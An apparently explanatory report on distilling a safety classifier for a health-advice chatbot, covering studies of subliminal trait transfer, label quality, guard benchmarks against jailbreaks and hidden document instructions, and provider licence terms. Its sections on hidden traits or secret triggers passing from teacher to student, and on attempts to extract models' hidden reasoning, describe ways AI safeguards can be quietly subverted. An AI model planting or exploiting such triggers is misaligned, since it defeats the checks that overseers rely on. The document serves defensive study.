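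A teacher may also pass on a trait that has no visible connection to the training data. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated and extended that study's main experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*.

The experimenters instruct a teacher model to love a certain animal, then ask it to continue sequences of numbers. A program deletes any answer that contains anything other than correctly formatted numbers. The experimenters then fine-tune a student, which is a copy of the original model without the instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining answers and ask the student to name its favourite animal. For comparison, they fine-tune a control student on numbers that the original model wrote without the instruction.

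Van der Weijden and colleagues confirmed that the preference can transfer, and also tested preferences for actors and politicians. In the most striking case, a Qwen student answered "Donald Trump" about 78% of the time, compared with 0.06% for the control. But some Qwen students named their teacher's animal less often than the control did, and Mistral's Ministral 8B showed almost no effect. Inspecting the data would have done little to reveal the bias, because a simple classifier could hardly distinguish one biased teacher's numbers from the control's.

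#### Why a shared starting model matters

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose a mechanism in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. The instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's activations in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student can fit those numbers by learning a similar shift, and if it started as the same model as the teacher, that shift also makes it favour owls. Another model represents owls differently, so the same numbers don't teach it the preference. When the researchers removed the learnt shift from the students' activations, more than half of the effect disappeared.

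Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that subliminal learning can occur when the teacher and student don't share a starting point, but the effect is much weaker. They trained many students on numbers generated by biased teachers and counted how many students showed a stronger preference than every control.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
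|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

The protection was less reliable when students learnt from the teacher's probabilities instead of its written numbers. The preference then passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and in one set of comparisons same-model pairs had no consistent advantage. These probabilities cover every token in a vocabulary of about 50,000 at every position in the text, while the soft label for a safety classifier is a single probability per category.

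*Beyond Owls* (2026) also found that the type of training target matters. A student trained on its teacher's token probabilities for filtered data learnt part of the teacher's skill at a numerical prediction task, with an average error of 3.73. A student trained only on the tokens the teacher chose had an error of 5.88, worse than the 5.46 from always guessing the mean.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the transfer of traits from teacher to student disappeared with full fine-tuning. Tang and colleagues, however, observed transfer in a small Pythia model that was fully fine-tuned, so a team shouldn't rely on full fine-tuning for protection. Nief, Fu and colleagues also found that the transfer depended on the system prompt. One Qwen student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the system prompt used in training, but in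 12.9% with an empty one.

#### What this means for a safety classifier

Nobody seems to have published a test of subliminal learning on a safety classifier. The closest experiment uses a network that recognises handwritten digits. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes the setup, which Cloud and colleagues introduced. The network has ten outputs for the digits and some extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to recognise digits. The student learns only to match the teacher's extra outputs on synthetic images, without seeing a real digit or a label. It still picks up some of the teacher's ability to recognise digits. The effect therefore isn't limited to models that write text, although the extra outputs in this experiment supply information that a safety teacher's labels don't.

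Labels alone can pass on a trait in some conditions. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had an unbiased student write number sequences and a biased judge choose between them. Each comparison gave one bit of information. Training on these choices shifted the student towards the judge's favourite animal. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar transfer through a judge's scores.

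Both experiments favoured transfer more than ordinary classifier distillation does. The judge and student used the same base model, and the student learnt to write the sequences that the judge preferred, whereas a classifier learns to predict labels and an encoder classifier cannot generate text that names a favourite animal. Magistrali and colleagues also selected the sequences that the instruction to love an animal made most likely, instead of asking the judge for an ordinary verdict.

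A trait can make a safety classifier harmful only by changing its verdicts, for example by making it pass dangerous advice about one company's drugs. If the training set contains such advice, the student will learn the bias directly from the teacher's wrong labels, and the doctors can find it by checking recall for each drug. Subliminal learning would matter more for a trigger that never appears in the training or test texts, such as a secret phrase that makes the teacher pass everything.

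A guard trained on long explanations from a teacher with the same base model most closely matches the conditions of the original experiments. An encoder trained on yes-or-no labels from another developer's model is probably much less exposed, and for many teams this is also the cheapest design. A team that wants to use the teacher's base model could train a second student from a different base on the same labels, then have the doctors read the replies that the two students classify differently. Most targeted defences are harder to use because, according to *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), existing methods require the team to know which trait it is looking for.

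## The routes compared on the same data

Scores for two classifiers show which route worked better only if they were otherwise the same. A team that fine-tunes an encoder on doctors' labels, then distils Llama Guard into a small generative model, has changed both the starting weights and the source of the labels, so it can't tell which change caused a difference in the scores. Nobody seems to have published a study that varies both across all the routes on one safety task, but several studies vary one and keep the other fixed.

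### One teacher, six students

Da Cruz Filho and colleagues offer the best comparison of starting weights, because they trained all six student models on the same Llama Guard 3 labels. Two students started as pretrained encoders, DistilBERT and MiniLM. A third was Qwen2.5, a pretrained 0.5-billion-parameter generative model trained with LoRA. Two more started from random weights: TextCNN, which detects informative short phrases, and BiLSTM, which processes the text word by word in both directions. The sixth was logistic regression on counts of words and character sequences.

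The table gives macro-F1 on a reference set of 1,176 harmful prompts and on 3,000 harmful prompts with adversarial wording. It also gives the share of 600 harmless prompts each model flagged and the median time per prompt on a desktop processor.

| Model | Start | Macro-F1, reference | Macro-F1, adversarial | Harmless flagged | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B (teacher) | | 0.556 | 0.588 | 4.8% | not measured |
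| Qwen2.5 with LoRA | Pretrained | 0.503 | 0.568 | 3.8% | 128 ms (8-bit version) |
| DistilBERT | Pretrained | 0.500 | 0.618 | 10.3% | 24 ms |
| MiniLM | Pretrained | 0.499 | 0.596 | 20.7% | 8 ms |
| Word counts | None | 0.529 | 0.533 | 25.2% | 1 ms |
| TextCNN | Random | 0.451 | 0.502 | 20.8% | 0.4 ms |
| BiLSTM | Random | 0.439 | 0.477 | 20.3% | 1 ms |

The word-count classifier came second on the reference set, ahead of every neural student. But both macro-F1 columns come from sets with no harmless prompts, so a model that flags more text of every kind can score higher there without being penalized for false alarms. The word-count classifier flagged a quarter of the harmless prompts, more than any other model. Those prompts were mostly lookalikes, on which word counts do especially badly.

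Recall and the false-positive rate together give a fairer comparison. DistilBERT caught 77.1% of the harmful prompts in the test and flagged 10.3% of the harmless ones. TextCNN, in a separate run, caught 48.7% and flagged 16.7%. Changing TextCNN's threshold couldn't make it match DistilBERT on both measures, because lowering it to catch more harmful prompts would also flag more harmless ones. These results are good evidence for starting with a pretrained model.

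The comparison between DistilBERT and TextCNN doesn't show how much of the gap comes from pretraining, because the models also differ in size and design. DistilBERT has 66 million parameters and TextCNN about 4 million, and their architectures are quite different. Separating these effects would require training DistilBERT's architecture from random weights on the same labels.

The Qwen student wrongly flagged 23 harmless prompts, while its teacher, which has 16 times as many parameters, flagged 29. The paper's conclusion presents this difference as supported by the 95% intervals, but they overlap (2.3–5.3% for the student and 3.2–6.5% for the teacher). The intervals do support the student's lead over the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard, which flagged 11.5% of the harmless prompts. These test prompts came from the same collections as the training data, which may have helped the students.

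The 128 milliseconds in the table is for an 8-bit version of Qwen, which had a lower macro-F1 on the reference set than the full-precision model (0.467 compared with 0.503). Based on these results, the researchers consider DistilBERT the best compromise between quality and speed. It is about five times faster than Qwen and catches more harmful prompts, but it flags nearly three times as many harmless ones.

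### Class weights and label corrections

To find out which parts of their method mattered, da Cruz Filho and colleagues retrained TextCNN several times, changing one thing each time.

| Training | Macro-F1, reference | F1, self-harm | Harmful caught | Harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.422 | 0.573 | 48.7% | 16.7% |
| Without class weights | 0.251 | 0.196 | 26.0% | 9.0% |
| Without label corrections | 0.443 | 0.623 | 47.8% | 17.3% |

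They call the class weights the only decisive ingredient. However, they kept the threshold at 0.5 in every run. Weighting a rare category has much the same effect as lowering its threshold, so a lower threshold might have recovered much of the lost recall without class weights. They didn't test this. A team that chooses thresholds on its own development set may find that weighting matters much less.

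The researchers corrected two kinds of labelling error by the teacher, Llama Guard. It often missed personal information, so they added that category to all 1,711 prompts from a collection of invented personal records. It also labelled some prompts from two collections of harmful requests as safe. For about 140 of these, they used the labels from the smaller Llama Guard. Where the smaller model also labelled a prompt safe, they used the category suggested by its collection, which gave 11 more labels, and dropped the remaining 90 prompts.

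The corrections affected less than 3% of the training data. Removing them raised macro-F1 by 0.021 on the reference set and lowered it by 0.013 on the adversarial set. Both changes are smaller than the 0.029 difference between the same network's reference scores in the main results (0.451) and in this experiment (0.422). Each version was run only once, so neither change is strong evidence of an effect.

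### The category that every model failed

Harmful advice, the category closest to the health-advice service's rule, was among the weakest for every model. It covers bad professional advice and other harm presented as advice. On the reference set, F1 ranged from 0.29 to 0.42 for the two Llama Guards and the three pretrained students. On the whole test, F1 was about 0.20 and recall was about 14%. The models labelled most of the missed prompts as safe and some as non-violent crime.

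Da Cruz Filho and colleagues argue that size can't be the problem if an 8-billion-parameter guard and a 4-million-parameter network fail in the same way. They blame the definition of the category and would narrow it to specialised advice. The definition may well be too broad, but the students' failures add little evidence for this, since a student would also fail if its teacher had labelled most harmful advice as safe. Only the two Llama Guards failed independently of those labels, and they belong to the same family.

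Before the health-advice team chooses a teacher to label its 100,000 replies, it should measure each candidate's recall on dangerous medical advice alone. Llama Guard caught 74% of harmful prompts overall, but a model with that average could still miss almost everything in one category.

### Human labels against model labels

*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people supply better labels than a teacher model, which a study that uses one teacher can't show. The data were German TikTok comments that might express hostility towards immigrants. Six crowdworkers labelled 5,000 comments. Several people labelled each of the 1,200 comments reserved for development and testing, but only one person labelled each of the 3,800 training comments.

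The researchers had GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5 label the same 3,800 comments, then a larger set of nearly 25,000. They fine-tuned four pretrained encoders on each set of labels, ten times each, and tested them all against the majority vote of the human annotators. The table shows the average macro-F1.

| Training labels | german-bert | ModernGBERT | gbert | XLM-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, 3,800 | 0.740 | 0.726 | 0.735 | 0.725 |
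| GPT-5.2, 3,800 | 0.736 | 0.760 | 0.736 | 0.724 |
| GPT-5.2, 24,774 | 0.718 | 0.771 | 0.759 | 0.752 |
| Qwen3.5, 3,800 | 0.708 | 0.724 | 0.716 | 0.692 |
| Qwen3.5, about 25,000 | 0.739 | 0.748 | 0.724 | 0.730 |

With the same number of labels, GPT-5.2 was about as good a source as the crowdworkers, and Qwen3.5 was slightly worse. With more than six times as many labels, GPT-5.2 produced a better classifier for three of the four encoders. For german-bert, the extra labels made the classifier worse, which the overall averages would not show.

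The human labels in this comparison were fairly noisy. The crowdworkers' agreement on the main batch was only 0.43 on a measure similar to kappa, and only one person labelled each training comment. Labels from two doctors who had settled their differences over a written policy would be harder to beat. A model that can recognise hostility in a short comment may also be worse at recognising a dangerous dose.

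#### Different kinds of mistake

The two sources of labels also led to different mistakes. All the models flagged comments about border control far too often. GPT-5.2 labeled them hostile 49 percentage points more often than the human annotators did, and more labels from GPT-5.2 would repeat that error. There were too few of these comments to affect the overall scores much, but the error would be a serious problem for a service where they were common.

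Classifiers trained on model labels were also more confident when they were wrong. Among classifiers trained on human labels, 2–14% of errors had a confidence above 0.90, compared with 11–30% for GPT-5.2's labels and 21–39% for Qwen3.5's. One likely reason is that the crowdworkers disagreed with one another, which pulls a classifier's scores towards the middle, while a single model applies the same mistaken rule every time. In a cascade that sends only doubtful cases to a doctor, the doctor would never see these confident errors.

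Some teachers mostly over-flag, while others mostly miss harmful content. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), gpt-5-mini's labels for hate speech matched human labels on 86.4% of about 7,800 texts. It labelled 748 texts hateful that people had not, and missed 270 that people had labelled hateful. Llama Guard 3 erred the other way in the CPU study, missing 26% of harmful prompts and flagging 5% of harmless ones. Students of these two teachers would therefore need different corrections.

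#### How the teacher receives the question

The wording of the labelling task made a large difference. Hakimi and colleagues first asked people for a single judgement on each comment, and agreement in the pilot was poor, with a kappa of 0.175. They then asked separately whether the comment refers to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrays these groups negatively. A comment counted as hostile only if both answers were yes.

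GPT-5.2 benefited from the same change. It labelled 30.2% of the comments hostile when given one question and 21.8% when given two, almost the same as the 21.7% in the human test set. With 3,800 labels, classifiers trained on the two-question labels scored 0.018 to 0.050 higher on macro-F1 than those trained on the one-question labels. The difference nearly disappeared with the full set.

The health-advice team could split its rule similarly. It might ask the teacher whether the reply recommends a dose, a drug combination or a delay in seeking care, and then whether following that recommendation could seriously harm this user. A correct account of a paracetamol overdose should get a "no" to the first question, even if it uses alarming words. The team could also see which question the teacher and the doctors disagreed on.

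In the same experiment, active learning had no reliable advantage over random selection, whether people or models supplied the labels. Hakimi and colleagues had already used a language model to discard comments that weren't about immigration, so even a randomly chosen comment was likely to be relevant. In the health-advice service, only one reply in 1,000 is dangerous, so it would still need a way to find those replies. But once it has a pool of replies about doses and drug combinations, elaborate selection may add little over random choice.

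### Labels from a vote of seven judges

A panel of teachers should in principle have fewer blind spots than a single teacher. Jeon, Medler and colleagues tried a panel at the accounting firm PwC in *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026). They collected about 563,000 replies from 16 chat models and had seven automated judges vote on whether each reply was harmful. Then they fine-tuned two Ettin encoders on the majority votes. Unlike the classifier in the CPU study, these encoders classify replies, which is what the health-advice service needs.

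The judges often disagreed, with a kappa of only 0.23. Some checked whether the chat model had complied with a harmful request, while others looked for content on a fixed list of hazards. Two judges, StrongReject and a prompted Claude model, agreed hardly more often than chance (kappa 0.033). A majority vote can cancel random mistakes, but here it also mixed different definitions of harm, so a classifier trained on the resulting labels doesn't enforce any single written policy.

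To get cleaner labels, the researchers kept only replies that all seven judges considered safe or at least five considered harmful. This removed 45% of the data and raised kappa to 0.81. Kappa was bound to rise, because the filter removed replies on which the judges disagreed. The higher kappa doesn't show that the remaining labels are right, since the judges can agree on a wrong label.

On an easy part of the test, the larger encoder had a higher F1 with what appears to be filtered training data than without filtering (0.900 against 0.851), but a lower area under the precision-recall curve (0.922 against 0.960). The smaller encoder showed the same pattern. The filter may therefore have moved the scores relative to the threshold without improving the classifier's ability to rank replies.

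#### Results by type of attack

The main test contained 42,899 replies from four recent chat models to prompts that the encoders hadn't seen in training. The prompts used four types of attack. Some asked for harmful content in a single message. Others put the request in an innocent-looking context, led up to it gradually, or divided it into harmless-looking parts. The table shows the share of harmful replies that each classifier missed.

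| Type of attack | Ettin, 150 million | Ettin, 400 million | Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single message | 30.5% | 13.2% | 61.8% |
| Misleading context | 39.3% | 18.3% | 63.2% |
| Gradual escalation | 33.2% | 17.6% | 74.8% |
| Division into parts | 50.6% | 11.6% | 67.1% |
| All | 42.2% | 14.6% | 65.8% |

The smaller encoder was weakest on requests split into parts. The encoders received only the final question and reply, not the earlier turns that would have revealed the purpose. These attacks were also hard for the judges, who agreed on them less than on any other type.

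Jeon and colleagues conclude that a larger encoder is more robust to such attacks, but much of the apparent benefit of size probably comes from a threshold that flags more text. The larger encoder flagged 13.4% of all replies and the smaller one 4.8%. The larger encoder's precision and recall imply a false-positive rate of nearly 10%, compared with about 2.4% for the smaller one. Across all thresholds, the smaller encoder ranked the replies slightly better, with an AUC of 0.939 against 0.929.

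#### The test labels don't match their description

This test has a more serious problem. According to the paper, each reply inherited its label from the prompt that produced it. Of the 1,400 source prompts, 1,200 came from AILuminate, a benchmark whose public prompts da Cruz Filho and colleagues describe as harmful by construction. At least 86% of the test labels should therefore be "harmful".

The results imply a very different figure. If a classifier flags a share f of the replies, then

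share harmful = f × precision / recall

This gives 4.3% (4.8% × 0.519 / 0.578) for the smaller encoder and 4.8% for the larger one. If 86% of the replies had really been labeled harmful, a classifier that flagged 4.8% of them could have had a recall of at most 5.6%, but the paper reports a recall of 57.8%.

A harmful share of 4% or 5% is plausible for replies, because recent chat models refuse most harmful requests. So the labels probably describe the replies after all, in which case they must have come from somewhere other than the benchmarks. Judges' verdicts helped define the easy part of the test, where the paper notes that the judges have perfect precision by construction. If judges also labelled the main test, their scores reflect agreement with their own verdicts, and the encoders' scores reflect imitation of the judges that trained them.

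The smaller encoder had an F1 of 0.547, compared with 0.385 for Llama Guard 4 and 0.767 for the best prompted judge. The source of the labels is unidentified, and these scores may show only how closely each model matches it, which undermines the paper's ranking. The labels don't affect the speed measurements, which were a few milliseconds per reply for the encoders and most of a second for Llama Guard 4.

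### Fine-tuning against prompting

The evidence comparing fine-tuned encoders with prompted models is stronger outside safety. Valdes Gonzalez (2026), in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, fine-tuned three encoders on four standard datasets and compared them with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table gives the best macro-F1 for each method.

| Task | Training examples | Fine-tuned encoder | Prompted model |
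|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of a film, full reviews | 25,000 | 94.8% | 96.5% |
| Opinion of a film, short phrases | 47,144 | 94.4% | 94.4% |
| Topic of a news story | 120,000 | 94.6% | 91.4% |
| Type of encyclopaedia entry | 560,000 | 99.4% | 98.8% |

The encoders did best where the categories followed conventions that a newcomer couldn't guess. For example, house style determines whether a story about a technology company's profits belongs under business or technology, and a model learns that style better from 120,000 examples than from a short prompt. A safety policy contains similar conventions, so the result is some reason to expect fine-tuning to work.

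These results give less reason to expect a trained classifier to work with few examples. The smallest training set here had 25,000 correct labels, split evenly between two classes. The health-advice service might have 2,000 from its doctors, and the harm it looks for is rare. A prompt can also include a full page of policy, which these tasks didn't need. Both prompted models are now well behind the best available, so the prompted scores would probably be higher today.

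The AI company Prem reports how much each training step added in its launch post for a small guard, *MiniGuard-v0.1*. The starting model, a generative Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters, had a macro-F1 of 52.5% on the test set of a public safety dataset. Fine-tuning on that dataset's labels raised the score to 85.0%. Adding a larger model's written reasoning to the training examples raised it to 88.6%, even though the finished guard doesn't write any reasoning.

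The second step is the informative one because the starting model and dataset stayed the same. Prem's gain is larger than those Nvidia's researchers and ThinkGuard reported from including reasoning in the training data. But it comes from Prem's own test, with one score per step, on text from the same source as the training data. The post also names two different models as the source of the reasoning.

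Prem's model did less well on the company's production data, and the training steps ranked differently. Prem reports these results only as a percentage of the score of an 8-billion-parameter Nvidia guard. The model trained on reasoning reached 85.6%. Adding about 1,200 synthetic examples built around misleading words such as "shoot" and "kill" raised this to 87.2%, and averaging the weights of the three best versions saved during training raised it to 92.3%. The same averaging had lowered macro-F1 by 0.1 points on the public test, so a team using only that test would have skipped the step that helped most on production data.

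### Unfamiliar sources and attacks

Such reversals happen partly because classifiers learn to recognise where a text came from. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured this with probes on four language models. It combined 18 collections, which included direct harmful requests, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, instructions hidden in documents, and ordinary harmless text. Many collections were entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so a probe could label their texts correctly just by recognising the collection.

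In the ordinary test, with training and test texts from the same collections, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of 0.996. Fomin then left one collection out of training, tested the probe on it, and repeated this for each collection. The AUC fell to 0.912. Across the four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points. Seven standard remedies, including giving the examples different weights and removing the activations' most source-specific directions, did not close the gap.

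False alarms also rose when the probe had not trained on emails from the same source. In the Enron collection, which contains only harmless business emails, a probe trained on other Enron emails flagged 0.8%, while one trained without any Enron emails flagged 17.4%. The Qwen student in the CPU study had a false-positive rate of 3.8%, but its harmless test prompts came from its training sources, so its rate on a new service's traffic could be much higher.

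Ready-made classifiers also had gaps. The next table compares three detectors that flagged similar shares of harmless text. The probe's results are for collections it was not trained on.

| Type of text | Llama Guard | Prompted Llama 3.1 8B | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests caught | 97.4% | 85.8% | 64.7% |
| Attempts to bypass safeguards caught | 28.9% | 60.0% | 59.5% |
| Instructions hidden in documents caught | 27.4% | 7.1% | 53.1% |
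| Harmless text flagged | 3.0% | 4.4% | 3.7% |

Llama Guard was excellent at the task it was trained for and poor at the others. The prompted model's results depended heavily on the prompt. Across four versions of the prompt, it caught between 11% and 93% of the hidden instructions, and its false-positive rate on that test ranged from 1.4% to 18.9%. Google's researchers had found no significant improvement from rewording a prompt for Gemini, but a smaller model or a less clearly defined task may be more sensitive to wording.

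Unfamiliar inputs to a health-advice classifier are more likely to be new kinds of bad advice than deliberate attacks. The team can run Fomin's test on its own data by training without any examples from one doctor, one generating model or one class of drugs, then testing on the examples left out. If recall on blood thinners falls from 90% to 60% when they are left out of training, the classifier has learnt particular drugs more than the general idea of a dangerous dose. It will probably miss similar cases for drugs that nobody has thought to include. Each repetition takes only hours with a small encoder.

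### Where the studies agree and clash

Most of these studies attribute the limit on accuracy more to the labels than to the network, but they disagree about what is wrong with the labels. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues blame badly drawn categories. Jeon and colleagues blame noise, because their encoders scored much higher where the judges agreed, but this argument is weak, since any classifier does better once the hard cases are removed. Hakimi and colleagues have the best evidence, because they changed only the questions they asked the annotating model and got better classifiers from the same texts.

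Their finding that model labels can match human ones is compatible with *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, where students trained on a model's labels did far worse than students trained on correct ones. The labelling model in that paper was small, and its labels were compared with correct labels rather than with single verdicts from crowdworkers who often disagreed. Both results fit the rule that a student does better with whichever source makes fewer consistent mistakes on the task. A team can check which source that is on its development set before it trains anything.

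It remains unclear whether a larger student performs better. In HarmAug, F1 rose steadily with encoder size. In the CPU study, a 66-million-parameter encoder caught more harm than a generative model over seven times its size, but raised more false alarms. At PwC, the smaller encoder ranked replies slightly better. These differences are small enough that the choice of threshold can reverse them.

The classifiers in the safety comparisons also mostly flagged between 2% and 25% of harmless text, while the health-advice service's target was a false-positive rate of 0.1%. A set of 600 harmless prompts is too small to measure a rate that low, because a single false alarm is 0.17%. One classifier can catch more harm than another at a 5% false-positive rate and less at 0.1%, so even the well-supported rankings could change. The team has to set each candidate's threshold to give the same low false-positive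 rate on the service's own harmless replies before comparing recall.

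## Contracts, licences and control of the model

The most accurate teacher on the development set may come with a contract that limits what the team can do with the teacher's labels. These limits also affect teams that don't distil anything. If the health-advice service rents its chat model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, the replies it checks are outputs of that company's model. Training a classifier on those replies uses the company's outputs, even if doctors supplied every label.

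### OpenAI's exception for classifiers

In its Services Agreement for businesses and developers, OpenAI forbids customers to use output to develop AI models that compete with its products and services, "except for a Permitted Exception". This exception covers models "primarily intended to categorize, classify, or organize data", as long as the customer doesn't distribute them or make them commercially available to third parties. A safety classifier kept in-house fits this description.

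OpenAI has kept the exception through several rewrites of its terms. In its *Business terms* (2023), the exception came directly after the ban. The May 2025 version of the Services Agreement moved it to the definitions, where someone who reads only the ban could miss it. A copy that OpenAI offers to US federal buyers, approved in April 2026, has the same wording.

The current public agreement dates from 1 January 2026, according to *OpenAI Business Terms* (2026), a page on ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms. ConductAtlas had recorded no substantive change by 21 October. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, override the agreement where the two conflict, but they do not withdraw the exception, so it almost certainly still stands.

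The exception for classifiers covers only accounts under the agreement for OpenAI's API and the business versions of ChatGPT, not its consumer services (ConductAtlas, 2026). OpenAI's EU terms for individuals also ban using output to compete with OpenAI, and the clause that ConductAtlas captured in July has no exception for classifiers. A doctor who labels replies by pasting them into a personal ChatGPT account may therefore produce labels that the team has no clear right to use. The team should do all its labelling through the company's own API account.

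### What counts as distribution

Running the classifier inside the paid health-advice service probably doesn't make it available to third parties, because users receive the replies it has checked, not the classifier itself. Giving the weights to a partner hospital or publishing them for free would be distribution. Selling access to the scores through an API would make the model commercially available, even if the team didn't share the weights.

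A classifier that loses the exception breaches the ban only if it competes with OpenAI's models, and a detector of dangerous medical advice might not. But OpenAI offers a moderation API and released gpt-oss-safeguard, so it could argue that any published safety classifier competes with it. A team that plans to publish or sell its classifier should ask OpenAI to write permission into the order form, which takes precedence over every other document in the agreement.

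The exception depends on the model's purpose, so a generative guard that writes a verdict and a short explanation can qualify. The exception would be harder to defend for a chat model trained to behave as if a guard were checking it, as in Qualcomm's soft-prompt system.

### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers to use its services to build competing products or train competing AI models without its approval. One of its support pages prohibits training any model on Claude's outputs without written permission. A classifier that catches bad medical advice hardly competes with Claude, so training one on Claude's outputs might comply with the commercial terms but break the rule on the support page. In a dispute the contract would normally carry more weight, but the support page is a good guide to how Anthropic's staff would react to an unapproved labelling run. A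 team that wants to use Claude as its teacher should therefore get written permission first.

Google's terms for the Gemini API forbid customers from developing models that compete with the service, and contain no separate permission for classifiers. Google Cloud sells access to Gemini models under a different agreement, so the team has to check which agreement it accepted.

### Open-weight teachers

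Using a teacher model with downloadable weights avoids most of these questions. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and Qwen3Guard both have the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model and doesn't limit training on the model's outputs.

Llama Guard 3 8B comes under Meta's Llama 3.1 licence, which permits training other models on its outputs but requires anyone who distributes such a model to begin its name with "Llama". The naming rule applies even to a student model with no Llama weights in it, such as a DistilBERT trained on Llama Guard's labels. The licences of the first two Llama Guards forbade using the models' outputs to improve any other large language model.

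ShieldGemma is covered by Google's Gemma terms. Under these terms, a model trained on Gemma's outputs to perform similarly to Gemma is a derivative, and anyone who distributes a derivative must pass Google's use restrictions on to the recipients. A student model trained to copy ShieldGemma's verdicts is probably a derivative.

| Teacher | Classifier kept in-house | Weights published | Classifier sold |
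|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | Yes, under the exception | Outside the exception, and forbidden if it competes | Outside the exception, and forbidden if it competes |
| Anthropic's API | Not if it competes; support page requires written permission | Same rule | Same rule |
| Gemini API | Not if it competes | Same rule | Same rule |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, Qwen3Guard | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Yes | Yes, with "Llama" at the start of the name | Yes, with the same naming rule if the buyer receives the model |
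| ShieldGemma | Yes, within Google's use restrictions | Yes, if the restrictions go with it | Yes, if the restrictions go with it |

### Licences on the training data

Public datasets also have licences, and some, such as BeaverTails and ToxicChat, permit only non-commercial use. Whether a model trained on such data inherits the restriction is legally unsettled, but leaving the data out seems to reduce accuracy very little. In the CPU study, da Cruz Filho and colleagues found that training only on commercially licensed data changed macro-F1 by 0.005, which is well within the variation between their runs.

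But that figure is an average over seven categories, and the licences may matter more in one of them. BeaverTails includes texts about health, and a health-advice team that drops it loses some of the few public examples close to its own rule. For research only, the team can train once with BeaverTails and once without it, then compare recall on dangerous medical advice. If the difference is large, the doctors can write replacement examples.

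### Contract and untested law

OpenAI assigns ownership of the output to the customer, so a dispute over a classifier would be mainly about breach of contract. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) likewise described the large-scale copying of American models as "a contractual violation". Google calls it intellectual property theft, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. No court appears to have ruled on whether an in-house or published safety classifier "competes" with a general chat model. Rulings may be slow to come because OpenAI's agreement sends most disputes to private arbitration, although either side can ask a court to order a stop to misuse.

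The agreement normally protects both sides from claims for indirect losses such as lost profits, but a customer who breaks the restrictions loses that protection. Damages still can't exceed what the customer paid OpenAI in the previous twelve months, unless the breach amounts to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. The cap might be a few hundred dollars for a team that only bought labels, but it would be much higher for a service that also rents its chat model from OpenAI. Knowingly publishing a classifier that the contract forbids might count as wilful misconduct, and then the cap wouldn't apply.

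The ban on competing models isn't on the list of clauses that outlast the agreement, so it is unclear whether the limits on a classifier end when the customer closes the account. A company should get a lawyer's advice before building a product on the assumption that they do end.

Developers have often distilled from closed models anyway. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open Olmo models at the research institute Ai2, calls the practice a long-standing grey area and writes that Olmo itself was trained using a mix of open and closed models. A lawsuit over a small medical classifier therefore seems unlikely. The developer is more likely to lose its account, and that risk has grown since early 2026.

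### The dispute over unauthorised distillation

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using over 24,000 accounts and 16 million exchanges to train competing models on Claude's answers. OpenAI and Google have made similar complaints. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* points out that the evidence comes largely from the American companies and anonymous sources, and that Moonshot has denied developing its models this way.

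OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, describes the company's countermeasures. OpenAI says it fears that someone could copy a model's skill at cyberattacks, for example, into another model that lacks the safeguards. The company now acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*.

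Measures against copying models aren't aimed at a team labelling health replies. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), from an industry body, separates adversarial distillation from the authorised kind, which includes adapting models to specialised domains such as the life sciences. The think tank CNAS (2026) notes that OpenAI offers distillation tools to its enterprise customers. But the measures also affect people who aren't copying models.

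#### Hidden reasoning

OpenAI withholds its models' full reasoning because that reasoning is especially useful for training. In an internal experiment, it trained one student model on the teacher's exact reasoning and another on what users normally see, including summaries of the reasoning. The student trained on the exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tests after the initial training, but after further training it kept its lead only at the largest computing budget tested, according to OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*.

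A classifier probably needs only a one-sentence reason with each verdict, so little is lost without the model's full reasoning. The team should ask only for a reason that a doctor could read and check. A careless prompt that demands the model's full internal reasoning could look like an attempt to recover reasoning from an earlier request. OpenAI reports that its new defences cut the average success rate of such attempts from 54.0% to 0.2%.

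#### Bulk queries and lost accounts

One of the campaigns that Google complained about consisted of just over 100,000 requests. The health-advice team would send about as many to label its 100,000 replies once, and 500,000 to label each reply five times. A provider can't distinguish the team's work from such a campaign by volume. It can look at the content, since every request from the team contains the same policy and asks for a short verdict, but an automated filter may act before anyone reviews the requests.

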